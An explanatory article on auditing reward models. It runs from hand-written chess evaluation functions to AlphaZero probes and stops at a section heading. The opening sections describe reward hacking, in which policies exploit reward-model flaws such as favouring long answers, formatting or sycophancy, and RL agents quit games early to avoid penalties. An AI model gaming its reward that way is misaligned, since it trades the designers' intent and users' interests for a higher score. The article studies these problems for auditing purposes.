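# Interpreting and auditing reward models, from hand-written evaluation functions to networks with billions of parameters

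## What a reward model is and what an audit asks of it

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers of AI systems use it during training as a stand-in for human judgement, because training needs scores for far more responses than people can compare. The system being trained, called the policy, gradually shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a mistake in the reward model can affect how the finished system behaves. An audit of a reward model is a systematic search for differences between what it scores highly and what its designers intended.

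In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Traditionally a designer writes the reward by hand, which works where success is easy to state, as in winning a game. It is harder to say what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), and nobody has a good formula for a helpful answer to a question either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead collect people's judgements and fit a reward function to them.

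### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually trained on a large set of comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Sometimes a language model picks instead, which is cheaper, as Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*.

To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two responses. Then

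$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid, or logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 in 100 annotators should prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Training uses the annotators' known choices to adjust the scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. An optimiser changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the rejected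 response (0.27 if the annotator chose A, 0.73 if the annotator chose B), so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, adding 5 to every score for one prompt, and nothing to the scores for other prompts, would not change the loss. If a medical answer scores 4.1 and a poem written for another prompt scores 2.6, an auditor can't tell from those scores which is better.

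### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model exists, policy training runs in a loop. The policy writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Wu describes several such algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can go, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so here too only differences count. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. They can also use a reward model without training the policy, through best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

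The annotators give no further input during this loop. If the score diverges from what the designers intended, training still pushes the policy toward a higher score. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy scores highly by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the designers wanted. It is older than language models. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

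The flaw in a learned reward usually starts as a shortcut in the data. Suppose annotators like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that partly tracks length will then fit the comparisons well, and the shortcut does little harm on answers like the ones the annotators saw. But the policy can write answers that no annotator compared, including long, empty ones. A reward model can thus look accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail once a policy optimises against it (how soon it fails depends partly on its size). Length is one of several known biases. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) also lists formatting and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

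Annotators also make mistakes, and Kaufmann and colleagues report the concern that an agent may learn to exploit them. In that case, the reward model is wrong even though it accurately reproduces its training labels, and an auditor who only checks it against more labels from the same annotators will not detect the problem.

Because the reward model is a separate object, auditors can test it on its own before any policy has trained on it. Kaufmann and colleagues count this among the benefits of learning the reward and training the policy in separate steps. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons and so leave no separate reward model to examine.

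### Other sources of reward in 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside learned scalar reward models, which return a single number. For mathematics and code, they often use automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. For open-ended tasks, many have turned to rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges the response on each, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Other language-model judges write a critique and then a score, and the section on reward models built to explain their scores returns to them.

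How much room this leaves for the scalar model is hard to establish. In 2025 Wu called scalar scores the most commonly used format of reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an October survey of models built for fast decisions, sets learned models that score a complete answer side by side with rule-based checks and with judges that write critiques, and calls the judges an emerging paradigm. Individual developers' reports are more mixed:

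- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that Chinese developer's models, describes rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models altogether in favour of rubric-guided data and a judge that generates text.
- *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rules, generative judges and outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete answer. Its developers value the outcome models for steady, cheap signals and consider them the more open to reward hacking.
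- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and gives its confidence that the response wins. A conversion then turns that confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, so the old formula survives inside the newer kind of model.

Three reports are a small sample, and none of them covers what other laboratories do. They suggest that the scalar reward model is still in use but is no longer the only source of reward. Lambert also treats RLHF as one part of post-training (the training that follows a language model's initial pretraining), alongside rewards from automatic checks.

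The newer signals still need auditing. A rubric's named criteria make the reward easier to understand, but a large network still decides whether a response meets each one. In DeepSeek's arrangement, the same network acts as both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning changes both roles together, so an audit describes the judge only as it was at the time of the audit.

### The reward head and its unnamed inputs

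A large scalar reward model generally begins as a base model, which is a language model already trained to predict text. The network splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, or stages of computation. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer adds to a running total, and the total after the last layer is the final activation.

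In an ordinary language model, the last step converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that step out and put in a reward head:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the final activation at the last token of the response, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in $h$ by its weight and adding up the products. The constant $b$ cancels when two responses are compared, since $r_A - r_B = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, so comparisons alone cannot determine its value.

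Nadaf's experiments include Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Its head has 4,096 weights, roughly one for every two million parameters in the model. Anyone with the file can print them out on a few dozen sheets of paper. (Some reward models have more elaborate heads. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examined, scores 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt.)

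The last step of a modern reward model has the same form as the evaluation function of an early chess program, which scores how good a position is. Both are weighted sums. The chess programmer, however, chose the terms of the sum, such as the number of pawns or the safety of the king. A reader who finds a weight of 3 beside "knights" knows what it does and can check the count on the board. Entry 2,317 of an activation has no such label. Training produced it without anyone deciding what it should represent, and it may well combine several things, so a reader learns almost nothing from knowing that its weight is 0.04. Almost all of the difficulty of interpreting a reward model is therefore in the layers that compute $h$.

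### Four aims of an audit

People who audit a reward model may want different things, and a method that provides one may not provide another.

An auditor may want to explain, in terms a person can follow, what the function computes and why a given response got its score. This can take an afternoon if the function has named inputs and a short list of weights. But an auditor can know the exact value of every parameter in a large network and still be unable to explain what it computes.

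Predicting a reward model's score on new inputs is different from explaining how the model computes it. Running the model gives the score, so the interesting predictions come from a description, such as "adding a bulleted list raises the score". Such a rule can be very reliable even when its author doesn't know which part of the network is responsible. A plausible account of the network's inner workings can also fail to predict anything.

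Auditors also search for inputs that the model scores wrongly. Judging a score wrong requires a standard from outside the model, so somebody has to decide which response should have won. One clear case proves a flaw, but failing to find one proves much less, because any search covers a tiny share of possible texts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, makes the same point about evaluations in general, that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

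Finally, an auditor may want to correct a fault in the function without breaking the rest of it. If a model favours length, subtracting a small penalty for every word lowers the scores of padded answers, but also those of long answers that needed the space. Whoever proposes a correction therefore has to test both whether the fault is gone and whether scores elsewhere are as good as before.

Researchers have pursued these aims unevenly, putting far more effort into finding wrong scores than into understanding how the model computes them. Nadaf calls behavioural evaluation of reward models mature and work on their internal mechanisms almost non-existent.

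### What the auditor has access to

With access only to scores, often called black-box access, the auditor submits prompts and responses and gets numbers back. This access is more useful for a reward model than for a policy, because the auditor can submit any text, including responses that no policy would be likely to write. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, points out that the results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, whatever goes on inside it. However, they cover only the inputs the auditor tried.

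Access to the weights, or white-box access, lets the auditor record activations, alter them partway through the computation and retrain the model. Every method of examining the network's internals requires this access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it also allows stronger attacks, which are searches for inputs that make the system fail.

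*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts that data in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and internal documents. The data can help an auditor find where a reward model's bias came from, which cannot be determined from the weights alone. If the model favours long answers, the annotators may have favoured them too, or the bias may have arisen during training. To check the annotators' preference, the auditor can count how often the longer response won in the comparisons, without running the model.

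According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as of January 2026 outside evaluators of the leading companies' systems rarely if ever received training data or model internals. In the deeper pilot projects, they received at most access for testing through an interface, some non-public documentation, the models' written reasoning, variants with fewer safety restrictions, one staff interview and private assurances from the companies. That list does not include reward models. Independent researchers who want to examine the internals of a reward model depend largely on those that developers have released, such as Skywork's.

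## Hand-designed evaluation functions: reading and tuning the weights

Chess has a perfect evaluation function in principle, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss if neither side makes a mistake, so three values would be enough. Nobody can compute it. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a game could unfold in about $10^{120}$ ways. He offered a crude approximation instead, built from what players already believed about good positions:

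$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P$$
$$\qquad -\ 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Δ is White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is 1 if White has a queen and Black has none. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns: doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by its neighbours, so that no pawn can protect it) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes losing it outweigh everything else on the board. The piece values come from the maxims of chess players. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimate.

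### One position worked by hand

Put a White king on g1, a rook on d7 and pawns on b3, f2, g2 and h2. Give Black a king on g8, a rook on f8 and pawns on c5, c6, f7, g7 and h7. (Shannon meant his formula for the middle game, but an endgame keeps the counting short.)

| Term | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
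| Doubled pawns | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 21 | 13 | +8 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+0.8** |

White is a pawn down, but the function scores White as 0.8 pawns ahead. The table shows that this is because Black's pawns on the c-file are weak and Black's rook has little room. A player who disagrees with the score can point to the line of the table that is wrong.

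The effect of changing a weight is just as easy to see. If $s$ is the penalty on a weak pawn and $m$ is the weight on mobility, the score of this position is $-1 + 2s + 8m$. Halving $m$ lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4. Setting $s$ to zero instead lowers it to −0.2, and a program would then prefer an even position, which scores 0, to this one. Shannon saw that a programmer could change a machine's style of play this way, for example by putting high values on positional weaknesses to make it a positional player.

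The program chooses moves by combining the evaluation function with search. It tries its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on to some depth, scores the positions at the end, and works back on the assumption that each side picks its best option. Shannon warned that the function makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, it counts White as a queen ahead even though Black can recapture on the next move. Programs therefore follow captures to their end before they evaluate, which is called quiescence search.

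### Piece-square tables and the number of parameters

Shannon's formula gives a knight 3 points on every square, although a knight is usually more useful in the centre than in the corner. Many later programs added piece-square tables. Each table holds 64 numbers for one type of piece, one per square, and the program adds the number for the piece's square to its evaluation. Six types of piece need 384 numbers. Programmers often keep one set for the middle game and another for the endgame, for a total of 768, and blend the two as pieces leave the board.

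Piece-square tables contain many more weights than the handful in Shannon's evaluation function, but a person can still read them. For example, someone can print the knight's table as a chessboard and quickly see whether the centre scores higher than the edge.

KnightCap, a chess program from the 1990s, had 5,872 weights, with 1,468 for each of four stages of the game (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, *KnightCap*). Many come in blocks of 64, so the number of separate ideas is much smaller. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, Kaneko helped develop a method that adjusts more than forty million weights on features of the position. Anyone can look up what a particular weight refers to, but a function with that many weights is too long for a person to follow.

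### Tuning by hand and by playing games

The oldest way to tune a weight is to change it, let the new version play the old one, and keep the change if the new version wins more. This directly measures playing strength, which is what the programmer wants to improve, but it takes a great many games. Chess programmers measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64% in a match. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) gives a margin of error of 2.1 Elo for a test of 60,000 games. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, a test of 600 games would have a margin of about 21 Elo, far more than most single weights add to the program's strength.

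According to the Chessprogramming wiki, tuning by play works for every setting in the program, including search settings, and accounts for how search and evaluation affect each other, but it takes more computation as the number of weights grows. Programmers with hundreds of weights therefore looked for methods that learn from positions without playing a match for every change.

### Fitting the weights to game results

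Peter Österlund, the author of the chess program Texel, described one such method on a forum for chess programmers in 2014. He posted as petero2 in *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, replying to an outline by another programmer, Álvaro Begué. The method starts from a large set of finished games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* suggests 64,000 very fast games between versions of the program. These yield about 8.8 million positions after the programmer removes the memorised openings and the positions where the program had already found a forced mate.

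The fit then runs as follows:

1. Label each position with the result of its game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw, 0 if Black won.
2. Run a quiescence search and take the quiet position that it reaches.
3. Compute the evaluation $q$ of that position and turn it into an expected result, $p = \text{sigmoid}(Cq)$, where the constant $C$ sets the scale. Begué found about 0.58, with $q$ in pawns.
4. Take the squared difference between the result and $p$, and average it over all the positions.
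5. Change the weights a little, recompute the average, and keep the changes that lower it. Repeat until nothing helps.
6. Play many games with the new weights to check that the program has improved.

Step 3 converts the rook endgame's score of 0.8, given above, to 0.61. The squared error is 0.15 if White won that game and 0.38 if Black won. Over millions of positions, if a weight is too high, the positions it favours will be lost more often than predicted.

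The sigmoid is the same curve that the Bradley-Terry loss uses for a reward model, but here it predicts a result from one position instead of a choice between two responses. Going from level to one pawn ahead raises the expected result from 0.50 to 0.64, while going from eight pawns ahead to nine raises it by less than 0.005. The fit therefore depends mainly on close positions, where the evaluation matters for choosing a move. A contributor whom Osterlund quotes in the same thread thought this might be why the method works so well, since in a fit to raw scores, positions that are already won would outweigh the fine distinctions.

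According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the method can fit several hundred weights at once in a reasonable time. The result is still a list of named weights, so a programmer can compare the fitted penalty for a doubled pawn with the 0.5 that Shannon guessed.

### KnightCap: learning from its own games

A program can also adjust its weights using changes in its evaluation during a game, a method called temporal-difference learning. If the evaluation is 0.5 now and 0.1 one move later, and neither player has made an unexpected move, the 0.5 was probably too high. Arthur Samuel introduced the idea in the 1950s with a checkers program. According to *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, he fixed the value of a checker and adjusted the other weights to bring each position's score closer to the scores of the positions that followed it.

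Baxter and colleagues adapted it to programs that search. KnightCap compared the positions at the end of its best line of search, not the positions on the board. Let $v_t$ be the evaluation of that end position at move $t$, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, and let the last value $v_N$ be the result of the game. After each game the weights changed by

$$\Delta w = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \nabla v_t \sum_{j=t}^{N-1} \lambda^{\,j-t}\,(v_{j+1}-v_j)$$

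The outer sum runs over the moves of the game. The gradient $\nabla v_t$ measures how much $v_t$ changes with each weight, so a term absent from the position gets no adjustment. The inner sum adds up the later changes in the evaluation, giving less weight to those further off. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, as in KnightCap, a drop on the next move counts in full and the same drop three moves after that counts 0.34 times as much. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Baxter and colleagues also ignored most rises that KnightCap had not predicted, since a rise often just means that the opponent blundered.

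They began with ordinary values for the pieces and zero for every other weight, and let the program play people and other programs on an internet chess server. Its rating before learning was 1650, the level of a decent club player. After 308 games in three days, it reached 2150, about master level. (*TDLeaf(lambda)*, their companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives a final rating of 2100, and the ratings are uncertain by about 50 points.) Two repeats improved at a similar rate and ended at a similar level.

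The 500-point gain was measured against a starting version whose only chess knowledge was the values of the pieces. A set of hand-coded weights, though slow to tune, came within perhaps 50 to 100 points of the learnt ones.

Two other runs went much worse. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, the program was rated around 1250 at first and had reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. A version that learnt from 600 games against itself scored 11% against the one that had learnt on the server. Its games against itself were too similar to one another, and too unlike the games that people play, to expose its mistakes. The learning rule was the same, so the quality of the weights depended heavily on the positions that came up in training.

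Baxter and colleagues could still follow individual weights as they changed. They plotted the castling bonus and the doubled-pawn penalty against the number of games played, separately for each stage of a game.

### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

The builders of Deep Thought, a chess computer at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, fitted its evaluation function to expert choices. Nowatzyk (2000) wrote the tuning program and described it from memory twelve years later in *DT eval tune*. The hardware held nearly 40,000 table entries, but separate software computed them all from about 100 parameters, so the designers only had to think about those parameters.

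The data came from 868 games between grandmasters. For each move the winner made, the tuning program treated every other legal move as worse. It then looked for parameters that would score the position after the winner's move above the positions after the other moves. To find them, it raised the target score of the chosen move slightly, lowered the targets of the rest, solved for the parameters that best fit those targets, and repeated the process. These comparisons are very similar to the ones used to train a reward model, with a grandmaster as the annotator and about thirty options instead of two.

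Agreement with the grandmasters kept rising for 20 to 30 rounds, but the parameters that produced the best play usually appeared after 10 to 15. Nowatzyk concluded that matching the experts' moves was not the same as playing well. During tuning, the scores of good and bad moves drew closer together, and the program matched more moves but played more erratically, so he added a correction to keep the scores apart. Some parameters applied so rarely in the 868 games that the fit could give them misleading values, and the team learnt not to tune everything at once.

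In one experiment, Nowatzyk let the fit set each value in whole tables freely, where the team had earlier assumed that values changed linearly. Murray Campbell, who had written the evaluation, inspected the odd-looking surfaces that resulted and recognised chess principles he had never put in. For instance, the bonus for advancing a pawn was larger near the centre and tapered off toward the far end of the board. Because every entry had a name, he could tell whether an odd value reflected a chess principle or an error. The effect on playing strength was small.

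Campbell and his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu later built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By its designers' account, Deep Blue's chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and the designers set most of those values by hand.

### Where the weights stop being readable

A named weight can still mislead, partly because terms overlap. In the worked position, Black's c-pawns were both doubled and isolated, so both penalties applied. Suppose that in a set of training games every doubled pawn was isolated and every isolated pawn was doubled. The results could then reveal only the sum of the two penalties. Penalties of 0.5 for doubling and 0.5 for isolation would fit as well as 0.9 and 0.1, or 1.2 and −0.2. Taken at face value, the last pair means that isolating a pawn is a good idea. Piece-square tables always have this ambiguity, because adding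 0.2 to all 64 entries of the knight's table and subtracting 0.2 from the knight's basic value leaves every score unchanged. A reader has to add such terms together before drawing any conclusion from one of them.

King safety poses a different difficulty, because an attacking piece has no single weight. One enemy piece near a king is usually harmless and three are often decisive, so programmers tend not to use a plain sum. If a table sets a penalty of 0.1 for one attacker, 0.4 for two and 1.0 for three, a knight that joins the attack adds 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on how many attackers are already there. The stage of the game has a similar effect. Deep Thought recomputed its tables before every search to suit the situation, so anyone who wanted the value of an advanced pawn had to look it up again for each position.

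The best weights also depend on the search. Shannon left forks and discovered checks out of his list of terms because a search of a few moves finds them anyway. A program that searches less deeply might gain from a term for forks, and one that searches further could do without some of the terms he kept. Nowatzyk could tune only on searches three moves deep (counting each side's move separately), while Deep Thought played with nine or more, and he found that tuning on deeper searches gave better results. The tuned weight for a doubled pawn is therefore the value that works for a certain program at a certain depth, and a programmer who copies the weights into another program has to tune them again.

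### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Research on autonomous driving offers a test of whether people correctly interpret functions that are simple enough to read. Its reward functions are often short weighted sums that give points for progress and subtract them for collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They devised eight sanity checks and examined ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from those papers' authors.

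One check compares a journey in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Everyone would agree that staying parked is better. The totals could be calculated for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

The next check measures how much risk a function allows. Suppose a function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision, and trips are 10 km long. Staying parked scores 0, a completed trip scores 10, and a crash at the halfway point scores 5 − 100 = −95. A policy that completes 9.5 trips for every crash therefore averages 0, the same as staying parked. That policy drives 100 km per collision, so the function scores driving above staying parked for any car that goes farther than that between collisions. If the penalty were 3 instead of 100, even the crash would score +2, more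 than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues computed this threshold for the nine functions and set it beside accident rates for American drivers. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.)

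The reviewers also checked for two definite faults, unsafe reward shaping and loopholes. Reward shaping rewards behaviour that the designer expects to help, rather than the outcome itself. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a driver from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the eight shaped functions among the ten came with an argument that the shaping was safe. Loopholes are patterns of bad behaviour that the reward encourages, and the reviewers found no catastrophic cases.

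The last four checks cover missing terms, redundant terms, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. They produce only warnings. All eight teams that told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the function until the trained car behaved well enough. Only one of the ten papers described its set-up thoroughly.

One argument for a mild collision penalty is that a program that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues accept this but recommend starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final function is still correct. They also say that their checks help find faults but are not a method for designing a good reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the checks for relying on manual work, and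 considers it impractical to verify by hand whether a function encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving.

That criticism applies much more to the search for loopholes than to the case of the parked car, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to check. The designers could see every weight, but they had apparently judged their functions by how the trained cars drove. A short formula is easy to audit, but someone still has to choose the cases and work them out.

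### Stockfish's switch to a neural network

Chess programmers, by contrast, had inspected their evaluation functions for decades and tested them in millions of games, but they still gave up writing them by hand. Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest in the world for years, used what its developers call a classical evaluation, a function of chess concepts that experts wrote and then tuned through test games. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network as an alternative. The network is called NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network, and came from computer shogi.

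In the Stockfish team's tests, the version with the network beat the one with the classical evaluation by 92.8 Elo over 60,000 fast games and by 89.5 Elo over 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads. A lead of that size means scoring about 63% of the points. The version with the network was stronger even though it examined roughly half as many positions per second. Stockfish 12 followed in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that it was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor, a figure that covers all the changes between the two versions. Stockfish kept the classical evaluation for occasional use until the developers deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

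The network's inputs are as easy to understand as any in Shannon's formula. In the original design, each input is a yes-or-no fact that combines the square of one king with the type, colour and square of another piece, such as "king on g1, enemy knight on f4". With 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece other than kings, and 64 squares for the piece, there are 40,960 inputs for each side's king. At most 30 of them are on at once. The first layer turns them into 256 sums for each side, using the same weights for both, about 10.5 million in all. Three more layers, with fewer than 20,000 weights between them, turn the 512 sums into 32 numbers, then another 32, and finally one score. Most moves switch only a few inputs on or off, so the program can update the sums by adding and subtracting a few columns of weights, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor.

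The weights came from training rather than from an expert's choices. The developers trained the network to reproduce the evaluations that a search of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. They have kept redesigning the network since. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed the redundant threat inputs and was up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18.

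Each of the 256 sums in the first layer is in effect a set of piece-square tables for each square the king can occupy, and a programmer can print any of these tables as a chessboard. But nobody decided what each sum should measure, and its effect on the score depends on all the others, because each later layer cuts off values outside a fixed range before passing them on. The old evaluation had an entry for doubled pawns. The network may well penalise them too, but to find out how much, a programmer has to compare its scores on positions with and without them, or search its layers for something that tracks them.

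## Small neural evaluators and reward functions: concept probes, saliency and simplification

Researchers can test whether a network's layers track a concept such as doubled pawns by fitting a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes to AlphaZero, a chess program that learnt entirely by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, so its activations would not necessarily match the terms chess players use.

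AlphaZero's network passes the board through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square. Two heads take the last layer's output as input. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head, which is an evaluation function, gives the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. AlphaZero also searches ahead when it plays, but the probes covered only the network.

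### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

In this work, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written terms, such as mobility, king safety and threats, and included Stockfish's total score. They wrote another 116, covering features such as forks, pins and having both bishops. A program can compute all of these for any position, so labelling examples takes almost no effort.

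Let $z_n$ be a layer's activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ the value of the concept there. The probe predicts $w \cdot z_n + b$, and the fit chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\,(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

The first term is the mean squared error over up to 100,000 positions from human games. The second term is a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The penalty pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, which deliberately keeps the probe weak. A powerful probe could compute the concept from the placement of the pieces, so its success would be poor evidence about AlphaZero. For yes-or-no concepts, a sigmoid turns the prediction into a probability.

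The team scored each probe on positions left out of its training data. For numerical concepts they used $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. As a control, they ran the same regression on the raw board, since some concepts, such as the number of knights, are easy to read from the board without any network. As a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers. They repeated all of this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved over a million training steps.

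Probes found many of the concepts in the network. Early in training they could barely predict Stockfish's total score, but from 64,000 steps onward a probe on the tenth layer or later reached an $r^2$ above 0.75. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with accuracy that rose through the layers, so the network looks ahead to some extent before the search begins.

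For threats and the balance of material, probe accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers had either discarded the information after using it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. An auditor who probed only the last layer would have missed the information.

Some concepts were hard to recover at any layer, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the bishop. A disproportionate share of the low-scoring concepts concerned pawns, possibly because the penalty on weights makes concepts that depend on many squares harder to recover.

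A good probe's errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong, and found 12 in which it was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function leaves such captures to the quiescence search. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, and the probe had apparently picked up information about the capture from its network.

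### From concepts back to the score

A probe shows that a concept is present in a layer, which leaves open how the concept affects the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran a regression in the other direction, predicting the value head's output $v$ from a list of concept values $c$:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The fitted weights form a short formula that a person can read, like Shannon's. When the inputs were only the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the usual piece values by 128,000 training steps. When the inputs were six of Stockfish's broader terms, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The weight on space stayed small.

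Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, reached a similar view before seeing these results, by going through samples of games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that AlphaZero handled material crudely at 16,000 steps and solidly at 32,000, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

The formula still only approximates the value head. Its terms can also overlap, so a small weight on space may mean that the mobility term already accounts for most of the effect of space.

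### What a probe can't establish

A high score means that a weighted sum of activations predicts the concept. The network may actually compute something else that is correlated with the concept, and testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the correlation holds there too. It may also compute the concept but never use it. McGrath and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they note that no particular value of $r^2$ is enough to show that a concept is definitely present.

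Low scores are ambiguous too. Suppose the network switches on an activation at the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A probe with few non-zero weights might cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Its score would then be below 1 even though the activations contain all the information.

To test whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change either the chess position or the network's activations and see how the output changes. Changing the position is awkward because altering one concept can alter others. If a queen is shielding its king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations avoids this problem but may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in play.

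Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried the direct approach. They had sets of 100 test positions, each set built around one strategic theme, and a vector of weights for each theme. Adding a little of the vector to AlphaZero's activations made it choose the recommended moves for that theme more often. The gain was larger for vectors that had identified their theme more accurately on unseen positions. That is better evidence than a probe's score alone that the network's choice of move depends on what the vector captures. (Methods for removing biases from language reward models, which a later section covers, rely on the same kind of intervention.)

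### Searching for concepts that people lack

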